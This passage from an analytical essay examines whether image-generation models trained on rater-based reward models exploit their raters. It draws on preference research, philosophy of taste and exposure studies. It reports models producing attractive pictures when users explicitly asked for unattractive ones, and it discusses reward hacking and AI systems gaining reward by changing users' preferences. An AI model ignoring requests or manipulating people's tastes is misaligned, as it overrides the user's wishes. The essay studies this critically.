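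The filter is defensible because a close vote may come from careless clicks, which are not useful for training. *HPSv3* reports average agreement of 76.5 percent among its raters, compared with 59.9 percent for the earlier data set HPDv2, and presents the increase as a sign of reliability. Guo and colleagues object that the filter discards disagreement, which is where unconventional tastes would show up. A close vote could result from either carelessness or differences in taste.

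The filter covered only the newly annotated pairs, about 652,000 of the 1.52 million in the final training set. Another 470,000 came from random samples of two older data sets, and 150,000 were choices that users of the image generator Midjourney had made among their own pictures. Some contested pairs must have entered through these sources.

HPSv3 gives each picture a spread as well as a score, to allow for errors and uncertainty in the raters' choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed a similar technique to find meaningful disagreement rather than to allow for error. They tested it on chatbot responses that raters had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness. When they combined the two sets without labeling which standard applied, the text could explain a 0.53 share of the variation, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 for the separate sets. The method had detected that the raters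 were following different standards. A developer could use such spreads to flag styles that divide people, but only if the data still includes the comparisons on which raters disagreed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also suggest steering a model away from outputs with a wide spread of scores. In their tests, this made a reward model prefer harmful responses less often. Applied to taste, the same method would penalise any picture that some people love and others hate, which would probably make the results bland.

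### Requests for unattractive pictures

People whose taste differs from the average can try asking for what they want. Guo and colleagues tested whether this works. They used the same 300 rewritten captions as in their reward model tests, each requesting "bad" qualities in two to four of 12 aspects of a picture. Image models from four families generated one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version.

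The table gives average HPSv3 scores for both pictures. Both are scored against the original caption, so a lower score in the last column means a less conventionally attractive picture. DanceFlux, Playground and SD3.5M-PickScore are each a version or relative of the model listed above it, trained further for general appeal.

| Model | Ordinary caption | Request for "bad" qualities |
|---|---|---|
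| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| SDXL | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| SD3.5M | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| SD3.5M-PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 |

All three models with extra training made more attractive pictures than their counterparts when the user had asked for unattractive ones. The effect sizes were −0.81 for DanceFlux, −0.59 for Playground and −0.70 for SD3.5M-PickScore, where zero means no difference.

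These figures don't all show the same failure. DanceFlux barely responded to the request, and in about 64 percent of cases its second picture fitted the rewritten caption no better than its first. Playground's score fell about as far as SDXL's, so its effect size partly reflects a more attractive starting point. It also satisfied the request less often. SD3.5M-PickScore's pictures stayed more attractive, but the test found no reliable drop in how often they satisfied the request.

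Reward models had similar trouble. In most pairs, HPSv3 gave the higher score to the picture that ignored the request, as described earlier, and it did even worse with emotions. Guo and colleagues edited happy pictures to look angry, sad or fearful, changing as little else as they could. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored the angry picture higher only 19 percent of the time, while BLIP did so 96 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or odd exposure. HPSv3 scored clean generated pictures of the same subjects 5.9 points higher on average, even though the prompt asked for the photograph's style.

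Guo and colleagues don't count any of this as a technical failure, and they may well be right about HPSv3, since its instructions left raters free to choose the clean pictures too. But raters usually judge pictures that someone else asked for, and a rater who dislikes blur has little reason to pick a blurred picture just because a stranger wanted one. A reward model can predict this rater's choice correctly and still be a poor guide to what the stranger would like.

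### A popular default and an ignored request

The case for following the average is strongest when the user hasn't specified a style. A model that receives the prompt "a harbour at dusk" has to choose some colours. If 72 percent of people like them rich, rich colours will please more users than muted ones, and the developer doesn't have to know anything about the person asking. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably favour general preferences by default, but they object when it overrides a user's explicit request.

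Suppose Ben asks for a picture of a harbour, gets an orange one, and adds "in muted greys" to his prompt. If the next picture is grey, he only had to add three words to get what he wanted. If it is orange again, it reflects other people's taste instead of his, even though only he asked for the picture. The popularity of orange harbours is a good reason to make the first picture orange, but not the second. Nano Banana's results suggest that developers can offer a popular default and still have the model follow requests that depart from it. Its ordinary pictures scored about as high as Flux Dev's, and its score fell by more than nine points on request.

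A default can still burden people who can't name what they dislike. Someone may find a model's pictures too glossy without knowing which words would change them. Guo and colleagues also worry that a default will gradually train users to share the majority's taste, which they call "reversed alignment". They argue that this could happen but do not measure it.

Defaults can also affect people other than the user. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reward models to adjust the random noise from which an image generator starts, leaving the generator unchanged. Their prompts, such as one for a doctor working at a hospital, did not mention race. After optimisation with HPS or ImageReward, more than 80 percent of the images that had shown Black people were classified as showing white people. With PickScore, the rate of sexualised or otherwise unsafe images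 rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, although the prompts included no such content.

These changes may not reflect average taste. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that reward scores for pictures of people at work followed the actual share of women in each occupation, so the reward models may partly have learned what is common instead of what raters like. Even if most raters preferred the altered pictures, that would be a weak defence, because a default that removes Black doctors from pictures affects how other people appear, while Ben's muted harbour affects only Ben.

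### Predicting one person's taste

A developer could avoid much of the conflict by predicting each user's taste separately. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* tested how well this works when people disagree. Its data consist of about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated images, each rated by 15 people. The researchers picked pairs of images that different users had ranked in opposite orders. A single score for everyone must be wrong about one of two such users, so its accuracy is no better than chance, or 50 percent.

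The personalised reward model was right in 61.44 percent of these conflicts when its training data included the user's other ratings, and in 55.23 percent when it had only a small sample of a new user's ratings. It therefore learned a little about private taste. Some of the errors are probably unavoidable, because many people gave two images almost the same score, and which one scored higher may have been accidental. In a broader test that also included pairs without a conflict, accuracy rose to nearly 80 percent when the researchers left out such near-ties.

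Making better use of each person's ratings might help. In *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026) select images on which they expect the public to disagree most, and images on which they expect the user to disagree with the public. They then borrow from models of other users who responded similarly. Their method treats controversial images as the most informative about a person's taste, because an image that everyone likes reveals almost nothing about how one person's taste differs from another's. The filter for HPSv3 treats controversial images as unreliable, which suits its different purpose.

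The researchers also used the personalised model to rewrite image prompts for six users, and collected 7,650 human comparisons between the resulting images. Based on the fitted scores, users would choose an image tuned to their own taste over the original 57 percent of the time, and over one tuned to another user's taste 54 percent of the time. Images tuned to someone else's taste also beat the originals, so much of the improvement was not personal.

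Images tuned to HPSv3 did worse than the originals, and the scores imply that users would choose them only 42 percent of the time. The researchers describe these images as generic and over-saturated. If HPSv3 had captured an average taste that these users shared, tuning to it should have made the images more popular with them overall, even if a few liked them less. But six users are too few to represent the public, and they were not the raters behind HPSv3. The personalised model predicted that younger people would prefer more saturated images, and most of HPSv3's raters were under 40. The saturated images may have exploited errors in HPSv3, or they may have suited its raters but not other people.

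## What raters choose and what they endorse on reflection

Even when a reward model predicts its raters correctly and users share the raters' taste, the result may be wrong because people don't always endorse their choices on reflection. Suppose everyone picks the picture of the orange harbour over the grey one. Some of them might wish they had chosen the grey one if they looked for longer or learned why they had picked the orange. Their revealed preference is what they pick when asked, usually quickly and once. Their reflective preference is what they would endorse with time, attention and knowledge of why the picture appealed to them. Training worked if the true reward is the revealed preference. If it is the reflective preference, the trained model may have exploited a weakness in its raters' judgement rather than an error in its reward model.

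### Wanting something and wanting to want it

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or lack some desire a second-order desire. A second-order volition is a stronger kind of second-order desire, in which the person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt's example is an addict who hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to move him to act, but it never does. A second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, takes the drug just as often but has no view about whether he wants to be moved by his craving, so someone who only counted their choices would find no difference between the two men.

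For taste, it matters whether a person only wants to have a desire (a second-order desire) or also wants it to determine what they do (a second-order volition). Frankfurt describes a doctor who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his patients, but does not want to act on the craving. An art critic might similarly want to be moved by a sentimental painting of a sunset without wanting to choose what she hangs on her wall that way.

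Frankfurt was explaining what makes someone a person, so his distinction does not by itself show that second-order volitions reveal what is good for someone. The distinction also depends on attitudes that people actually have, and few raters have ever considered whether they want their fondness for orange skies to guide their choices. Frankfurt allows that adults can be more or less wanton, and most of us probably are wanton in our preferences about harbour scenes.

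A dispositional theory avoids this gap because it depends on what people would value, whether or not they have thought about it. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999) says that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis lists five questions this definition leaves open: what valuing is, what kinds of thing it applies to, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence necessarily holds.

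Most of these questions have practical versions for an image model. Valuing might consist in having a second-order volition. The thing valued might be a single picture or a model's whole style, and someone can value an orange harbour without valuing a model that makes nothing else. The ideal conditions might be an unhurried second look, perhaps with an explanation of what caught the rater's eye. Requiring years of training in art would be a different proposal, because it would make the standard an expert's.

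For taste, the hardest question is who "we" are. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) considers what such theories should conclude if people's responses don't converge. Smith (1989), in the same symposium as Lewis, ties rightness to what anyone would desire after deliberating according to valid principles of reason. He suggests that if there are no such principles, one could adopt a relativistic version. It is hard to imagine a principle of reason about how orange a dusk should be, so the reflective standard for pictures has to be relative to the person. It can show that Ana made a choice she wouldn't endorse on reflection, but it can't settle her dispute with Ben.

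### More engagement and less satisfaction

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examine what happens when a well-meaning company treats users' choices as their preferences. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping someone would move them out of reach.

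In their model, an online platform shows a user one item after another. The user has an impulsive self and a considered self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability p, the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. After each item, there is a probability q that the considered self still wants more. Each item is worth v on average to the considered self while its interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and takes up time worth W. The visit therefore has a worthwhile phase and, if the impulsive self keeps going, a wasted one:

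expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the considered self does not visit. The table shows results for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Some impulsive appeal | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
| Strong impulsive appeal | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
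| Maximum before the user quits | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 0 | 0.93 | 15 | 7.5 |

The last two rows have the same number of items per visit, but one leaves the user with nothing and the other with more than the original did. A platform that measured only the length of visits could not tell them apart. If it kept increasing the impulsive appeal, engagement would rise steadily until users suddenly stopped coming.

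Impulsive appeal can benefit the user in this model. Suppose that raising p also makes the items more enjoyable, so that v climbs from 1.5 towards 1.9 as p goes from 0 towards 1. The user's benefit then peaks at 6 when p is 0.5, compared with 5 when nothing appeals to the impulsive self. Past that point the benefit declines, although engagement keeps growing. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a platform needs to know what kind of content it has, and that it would be a mistake either to distrust everything with impulsive appeal or to always trust engagement.

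Raters don't decide how long to stay, so the model applies to them only by analogy. Suppose raters make 80 percent of their choices on impulse, always picking rich colours, and the rest after consideration, always picking grey. The reward model will learn a gap of ln 4, or about 1.4, in favour of rich colours. It would learn the same gap if 80 percent of raters preferred rich colours after long thought. A dissatisfied user eventually protests by leaving, but a rater who is tired of orange harbours still has to pick one of the two on the screen.

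Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the considered self has the person's actual preferences. They don't argue for this at length, and their mathematical model would work just as well under the opposite assumption. Whether an AI model can exploit its raters depends on which assumption is right, so the choice between them needs a separate argument.

### Whether a model can exploit its raters

The argument runs as follows:

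1. Raters' choices count because they are evidence of what raters value.
2. Some choices come from a response that the rater would disown.
3. A choice that comes only from such a response is not evidence of what the rater values.
4. So a model that raises its score only through such responses exploits its raters.

Perhaps a choice between two pictures should count in its own right and not merely as evidence, just as a vote counts however the voter arrived at it. This is plausible for someone choosing a picture to keep. But a rater usually judges a picture that someone else asked for and never sees it again. Developers collect these choices to predict what people will like later, so they have little reason to follow a choice that doesn't predict this. A developer could still decide to optimise for quick choices, for example because they sell subscriptions. The drift would then not be a hack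 by that developer's standard, whatever users came to think of it.

The evidence that raters would disown some responses is mostly indirect. For instance, Laeng and colleagues suspect that viewers who have to choose between two paintings pick the more conspicuous one even if they like both equally. Someone who learned this about their own choice might take it back, or might answer that catching the eye is part of what a good picture does. Learning why you like something doesn't have to make you like it less. For example, someone can know that they like a harbour because it reminds them of a childhood holiday and still like it.

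Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in the behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. A rater who clicks on the conspicuous picture without liking it any better wants it only in the behavioural sense, while a rater who adores sentimental sunsets and is embarrassed about it is genuinely attracted to them. Frankfurt's test could discount both choices. Heathwood's would discount only the click on the conspicuous picture, and it doesn't require anyone to disown a desire. That result seems better for pictures, since embarrassment is a weak reason to conclude that somebody's pleasure is worthless.

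The argument also depends on the word "only" in the third premise. A richly coloured harbour may both catch the eye and be pleasant to live with, as in the version of Kleinberg and colleagues' model where enjoyment rises with impulsive appeal. Showing exploitation would require removing the response that raters disown and checking whether any of the gain remained. If half of it did, the model would have both learned something about its raters' taste and exploited them, so a single verdict on the whole drift would be wrong.

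Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, so if raters reliably reward something they would reject on reflection, the model will produce more of it, whether or not it is scheming.

### Attractive faces and the question asked

The clearest evidence that raters give responses they might disown comes from an experiment by Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. They recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. One group ranked them by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

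The experimenters told participants that AI had generated all the faces, but half were real photographs. This let them compare the two real photographs in each set, neither of which could contain a generator's mistakes. For each participant, they averaged how much more attractive the higher-ranked photograph was than the lower-ranked one. The average difference was reliably above zero under both instructions, with p-values of 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetic preference. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) The difference was larger under the aesthetic instruction, with a p-value of 0.028.

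If raters are asked which photograph is more faithful, favouring the more attractive face looks like an error. A photograph's fidelity doesn't depend on how attractive its subject is, and raters who understood the question would presumably accept this. If they are asked which picture they like, the same preference may simply be taste, with nothing to correct.

A few features of the experiment weaken the case for error. Participants had to rank the photographs even if they saw no difference in quality, so some may have used attractiveness to break ties, which would not have made their rankings less accurate. Better lighting or a sharper lens might also make a face look more attractive. If so, participants were partly responding to image quality. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, and Mannering and colleagues concede that the rankings may have influenced the ratings.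 Nobody asked participants whether they would disown their choices. People who took longer over the survey tended to favor attractive faces less, as one would expect if reflection reduced the effect, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Mannering and colleagues then used the answers to simulate a leaderboard. Sites that rank image models often use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. They picked the less attractive real faces (average attractiveness rating 34.1) and the more attractive generated ones (67.9), and ran 10,000 simulated tournaments between the two groups. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. Among participants who had ranked by fidelity, the lead was still 117 points.

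When more attractive real faces were matched against less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by only 12 points. The attractiveness gap was also much smaller this time, at 63.5 to 53.7, so the two leads are not directly comparable. The researchers chose the teams to differ in attractiveness, using ratings from the same people whose rankings decided the matches. They say the simulation demonstrates a vulnerability and does not measure how far any existing leaderboard is distorted.

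Reward models trained on human choices also tend to favor attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues used an image editor to vary 40 attributes of 100 faces, one at a time, and checked how the scores changed. Of these attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and another preference model, MPS (0.49). It ranked fourth for ImageReward, at 0.30. Two scoring models that were not trained on human preferences did not show this pattern. The editor may have changed more than one attribute at a time, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in two collections of real photographs.

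A higher correlation may be less of a fault than a lower one, depending on what the raters were told to judge. PickScore's raters were told to click the image they personally preferred, so its correlation of 0.64 may accurately reflect what they liked. ImageReward's lower correlation is easier to call an error, because its raters were told to judge fidelity, fit with the prompt and harmlessness.

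The same goes for the remedy that Mannering and colleagues propose, which adjusts each score according to how attractive a second model judges the face to be. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the adjustment cut the correlation between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. This is an improvement if the score is supposed to measure image quality, but if it is supposed to measure what raters like, the adjustment removes part of their taste without checking whether any of them would have wanted that.

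Mannering and colleagues gave image models the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used HPSv2.1 to adjust the random noise from which each picture starts. With PixArt-α, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a fault whatever the raters were asked, because a user who asks for an unattractive face should not get an attractive one just because raters prefer it.

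### Sentences that impress once

Readers may enjoy a piece of writing at first and regret that response a moment later. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay on taste draws on the post *Hydrogen Jukeboxes* by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who had been reading fiction by the language model R1. Nostalgebraist borrowed the term "eyeball kick" from the poet Allen Ginsberg for a showy phrase that grabs the reader's attention. In one example, a jar of laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards like amber. In another, a woman's shadow comes loose from her feet and lies coiled under the kitchen table.

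Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, noticed that different models relied on the same few devices. The models join something abstract to something concrete, reuse a few images, such as echoes, whispers and heartbeats, and introduce one idea and then replace it with another. Coagulopath reports that R1's style becomes recognisable after about ten samples.

Alexander's explanation is that these models were probably trained on the ratings of people with little literary education, and picked up superficial tricks that work on such readers. He parodies the style with "the whispering echo of a granite conundrum", which he thinks sounds literary for half a second, until the reader realises that it means nothing.

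Alexander makes two complaints here, and they call for different verdicts. Some of R1's phrases turn out to be meaningless once the reader pays attention. A rater who chose one mistook it for a meaningful phrase and would presumably disown the choice after noticing the error. But Alexander grants that other phrases do make sense, and that one of them is fine except that it grates when something like it appears every three sentences. A rater who liked that phrase was not mistaken about it. The problem is that the model uses the device too often, as with ChatGPT's goblins.

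A simple calculation shows how far ratings can diverge from a reader's experience. Suppose a device adds 1 point to a reader's enjoyment the first time and 0.25 points less each time after that, so its effect is negative from the sixth use on. Raters who each see it once will all report a gain of 1 point. A developer who multiplied that by 17 uses would expect a gain of 17 points, but a reader who met all 17 would end up 17 points worse off. The raters answered correctly about a single story, without being careless or impulsive, but the training process applied their answer to every story.

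This account fits what many readers report, but Alexander supports it with examples and an explanation, not measurements. He doesn't cite ratings of the same passages before and after repeated reading, or evidence that the original raters lacked training. He also quotes *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, an essay whose Kenyan writer says ChatGPT's prose resembles what pupils learned for a national exam, when they memorised impressive vocabulary and opened their compositions with a proverb. Alexander sees this as the same trick under the same pressure, with examiners in place of raters. The essay could also show that some people were taught to value ornate, formal prose and still value it on reflection. A rater with that schooling might still endorse the jar of laughter after many readings.

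### Light pleasures, second thoughts and paternalism

The reflective standard leaves room for silly pleasures such as cartoons, pop songs and pictures of kittens. It requires only that the person endorse the enjoyment, as most people do, and the enjoyment needs no academic justification to be legitimate. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a thoughtful host would not ban potato chips. On reflection, a guest may want some, but fewer than they will eat if the bowl stays full.

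Alexander's essay compares AI prose to the rainbow colours, sparkles and smiling animals that delight his small children, and counts both as cheap tricks. The children are a test case for the reflective standard, because Frankfurt classes all very young children as wantons, who have no second-order volitions to frustrate. By that standard, a sparkly poster does not exploit a toddler who loves it, at least as far as the child's present attitudes go. Someone who still thinks the poster is in bad taste must be appealing to the judgement of more sophisticated viewers.

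A more serious difficulty is that someone's considered view of a picture may change again, and there is no obvious point at which they have thought for long enough. Reflection can also make people less honest. A person who learns that critics despise Thomas Kinkade may, to seem cultivated, disown a sincere liking for his paintings of cottages. Strictly, reflection should draw on why the picture appealed to them and not on what critics think, but in practice it is hard to tell people about one without the other.

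Quick choices are also unstable, especially when the preference is slight, so this difficulty favours revealed preference less than it first appears to. It does suggest treating a response as disowned only if the person rejects it repeatedly and for reasons that concern the picture. This cautious rule would leave many drifts undecided, probably including a mild increase in saturation, which people barely notice and have no settled view about.

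Paternalism is also a danger. A developer who believes that raters don't really want what they choose can replace their taste with the developer's own and call the result their reflective preference. In principle this violates the standard, because the verdict belongs to the rater. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, knows without being told that he hates the drug. But asking people to reflect is slow and expensive, so in practice developers will be tempted to guess. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that some people can't stop eating nuts while others have no trouble with them. Applying one correction to everybody, such as subtracting attractiveness from every score, will overrule some people who would have stood by their choice.

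These worries make it risky to train on the reflective standard. They matter less when using it to diagnose drift that has already happened, because a developer who finds that raters reject their own choices on reflection has learned something, even without knowing what should replace those choices.

### Tastes that change with exposure

A rater's reflective preferences can change, though the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. People come to like things through exposure, and an image model with millions of users exposes many people to its images. If those users end up loving orange harbours because they have seen thousands of them, it is unclear whether the model has satisfied their taste or created it.

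The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like something more after repeated encounters. *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure* (Cutting, 2003) reports six studies of this effect using Impressionist paintings. Adults tended to prefer the paintings that had appeared in print more often. Their preferences were not related to whether they recognised a painting, or to how complex or typical it looked. Exposure therefore seemed to influence their preferences without their knowing it.

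Publishers might print the better paintings more often, in which case adults would prefer them for their quality. Cutting found that children's preferences had no relation to how often the pictures had appeared. This could mean that adults' preferences come from years of seeing the pictures, or that children can't yet tell which paintings are better. He therefore also varied exposure experimentally, and found that its effect depended predictably on how familiar each picture already was in the culture. He concluded that mere exposure helps to maintain the artistic canon.

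Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) tested whether repeated exposure increases liking regardless of a painting's quality. With repetition, viewers came to like Kinkade's paintings less and Millais's more. According to the University of Leeds account, Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, took this to mean that quality affects liking alongside familiarity. If he is right, repetition would tend to reveal when a style is worse than it first appears, and someone's liking after long acquaintance would be better evidence of quality than their first impression.

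But the researchers chose their examples of bad art partly by how their own liking changed with exposure. They dropped some other paintings that they had come to find smart, funny, quirky or bizarre and had begun to like, reasoning that they should have liked bad paintings less after seeing more of them. This was a sensible way to avoid mislabelled examples, but it partly assumes the effect that the experiment was meant to test, because it excluded paintings that had grown on the researchers.

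The effect of exposure also depends on how people look at a picture. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, viewers with little experience of art came to like difficult portraits more when they evaluated them repeatedly, but not when they merely became familiar with them. The researchers attribute the change to viewers working out how to make sense of the portraits. Viewers with more expertise came to like the portraits more even from familiarity alone, perhaps because they tried to make sense of them unprompted. Liking that develops this way seems a better candidate for endorsement than liking that comes from passive repetition, since the viewer can explain what they now see in the picture.

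However, a cause unrelated to art doesn't by itself disqualify a taste. In *Taste in Art* (Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring, 2017), people attended one of three lectures. A lecture with images of stained tissue samples raised their ratings of certain abstract pictures, a lecture on art history raised their ratings of all the art shown, and a lecture on the history of a town, without pictures, raised none. Nobody would call the effect of the tissue images exploitation, and if an accidental origin made a taste suspect, almost every taste would be suspect.

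### When a liking that the model helped to create counts

A model that shapes its users' taste differs from a biology lecture because training may reward the model for changing that taste. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes this formally. Standard reinforcement learning evaluates everything that happens with one reward function. The paper instead uses a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ stands for what the person currently cares about and can change in response to the AI system's actions. The same event may then be good under the person's earlier θ and bad under the later one.

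Ben started out rating grey harbours at 8 and rich ones at 2. Suppose that after a year of rich harbours he rates grey ones at 3 and rich ones at 4. The move from grey to rich pictures is a loss of six points by his earlier taste and a gain of one point by his later taste. If we judge each picture by his taste when he sees it, his rating has fallen from 8 to 4.

Suppose instead that Ben still rates grey harbours at 8 but now rates rich ones at 9. He has gained a new pleasure, whereas in the earlier case he mostly lost an old one. A reward model trained on his comparisons could not distinguish the two cases, because he prefers rich harbours by one point in both, and comparisons show only the difference between ratings. A system that is rewarded for Ben's choices can therefore succeed by making him enjoy the alternative less.

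The paper compares eight notions of alignment for such settings and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. Ben's case shows why. If we judge by his earlier taste, he may never acquire a new one, even one he would be glad of. If we judge by his later taste, any influence that succeeds in changing his taste will count as justified. Requiring approval by both standards would have prevented the spoiling, but would also rule out most of the ways people learn to like unfamiliar art. Lewis saw a related problem in his own theory. He denied that it makes different things valuable whenever our dispositions differ, but admitted that it "comes too close for comfort".

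Much of this may not apply to image models today. If a rater sees a picture for six seconds and never returns, the policy gains nothing by changing that rater's taste. It has an incentive to do so only if training rewards it for choices that the same people make later, after its pictures have affected them. But taste can also drift through the data, without any such incentive. Some of HPSv3's training data came from Midjourney's users, who may have grown fond of Midjourney's style by using it. If so, a reward model trained on their choices would steer other image models toward that style, and those models would spread the taste to people who had never shared it.

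Some preferences clearly should count even though a model helped create them. If Ben asks for a month of orange harbours to find out what other people see in them, and ends up enjoying them, his earlier and later selves both endorse the result. Meskin and colleagues could say what they had come to enjoy in the paintings they dropped, which is also a reason to take their new preference seriously. The case for counting Ben's preference is much weaker if he never asked for the harbours, can't say what he likes about orange, and would be annoyed to learn how he came to prefer it.

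Some people fall between these cases. They never wanted a new taste, but they acquired one and are content with it. Their contentment is some evidence in the model's favour, but it is weaker because the model helped produce it. Comparing them with similar people who had not used the model would show how much it had changed their taste, but not which group's taste was better.

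## Expert judgement as a standard of taste

Comparing people who have used an image model with people who have not may show how their tastes differ, but not whose taste is better. One proposal is to ask experts. If good critics can supply the true reward, a popular drift is a hack whenever the score rises while the critics think the work has become worse, even if raters enjoy it. This standard is stricter than a person's own reflection, because critics may reject a picture that Ana would defend for the rest of her life.

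### Hume's true judges

The best-known argument for this proposal comes from the philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume holds that beauty exists in the mind of the person who perceives it, not in the object, so a feeling about a poem can't be false in the way that an opinion about its date can. Yet he thinks nobody takes seriously a reader who considers the minor poet John Ogilby as good as Milton, any more than someone who says a molehill is as high as a mountain. Some tastes must therefore be better than others.

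Hume explains this by comparing taste to the senses. We don't ask a man with a fever to judge flavours. People's minds are similar enough, he argues, that certain qualities naturally please them, and when such a quality fails to please, the fault usually lies in the observer. He gives five marks of a good observer, whom he calls a true judge:

- Delicacy is the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which one man detects leather in a barrel of wine and another detects iron. Bystanders laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong.
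- Practice means long experience of an art, and also looking at the same work more than once.
- Comparison means knowing better and worse examples. Hume says that even the coarsest painting has some brightness of colour, which will delight a person who has seen nothing finer.
- Freedom from prejudice means forgetting one's friendships and quarrels with the artist, and taking the point of view of the audience for whom the artist made the work.
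- Good sense is needed to see whether the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose.

Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges, who he admits are rare. One critic's opinion is not enough, so there is no standard to apply where critics disagree. The art history students described earlier agreed with each other about abstract works only slightly more than psychology students did, which suggests that critics may often disagree about such works.

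Identifying the true judges is also hard. The standard is circular if good art is what good critics like and good critics are those who like good art. Hume replies that whether someone has delicacy or good sense is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. He also points to works that have lasted, such as Homer's poems, which pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in eighteenth-century Paris. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* (2010), an essay on a personal website, reads him as using these works to select the critics, who can then judge new ones. Choosing critics this way avoids the circle, but Cutting's evidence that exposure helps maintain the canon makes survival a less independent test than Hume supposed. Someone who appreciates Homer or Impressionist painting also may not be able to tell good anime from bad.

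*The Algorithmic Eye*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that large language models may be the closest thing yet to Hume's true critics, since they have access to more examples than any person and can compare them instantly. It also argues that they have fewer personal prejudices. But reward models trained on human choices favour attractive faces, as their raters do, so broad experience doesn't guarantee freedom from prejudice. Hume's standard also rests on what pleases people, so a model's verdict would matter only as a prediction of what pleases them.

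Hume allows that even true judges can disagree without being at fault, because they differ in temperament or in the customs of their time and country. A reader may prefer the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. Some people like simplicity and others like ornament, and Hume sees no standard that could decide between them.

Hume's essay supports different verdicts on the turquoise harbours, depending on why people like them. Hume describes a florid, superficial beauty that pleases at first and soon palls. If the harbours are like that, raters' enjoyment does not justify the drift, which is a hack by the critics' standard. If liking them is a case of preferring ornament to simplicity, the drift is blameless. Hume also says of the features that critics call faults, "If they are found to please, they cannot be faults". A critic who objects to saturated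 colour therefore has to show that people's pleasure comes from something else in the picture, or that it would not survive practice and comparison, rather than just cite a rule against bright colours.

### Why anyone should care what critics like

Suppose Ana is happy with her orange harbours and every true judge prefers grey ones. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why someone in her position should care. The 2010 essay reports his answer, which is that we have reason to follow ideal critics only if doing so would bring us more aesthetic pleasure. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) describes the theory behind this answer, in which a work's value lies in its capacity to give rewarding experiences to critics whose sensibilities let them fully appreciate masterpieces. On this account, the critics' preferences show Ana what she could enjoy if she developed her own sensibility.

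The essay contrasts this with Jeffrey Wieand's view. Wieand doubts that people can change their taste very much, and thinks the true judges tell us only whether our taste is good or bad. That would let a developer call Ana's taste bad, but would give her no reason to want a different model.

Levinson's answer makes the critics' verdict a prediction about the user, which can be wrong. If Ana would come to enjoy the grey harbours more than the orange ones after some practice, a model that kept giving her orange ones would serve her badly, though she might never complain. Otherwise, the critics have given her no reason to give up the orange ones.

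How often such predictions succeed depends on how much people vary. The 2010 essay treats the standard as the peak of a distribution of people's capacities for pleasure, and notes that the wider the distribution, the less the peak predicts about any individual. In the Vienna ratings of abstract paintings, shared taste accounted for about 19 percent of the variance, so even a perfect measure of it would correlate with one woman's ratings at only about 0.43. No single ranking, from critics or anyone else, could do better on average. However, the ratings record what the women liked that day, whereas Levinson's claim concerns what they could learn to like.

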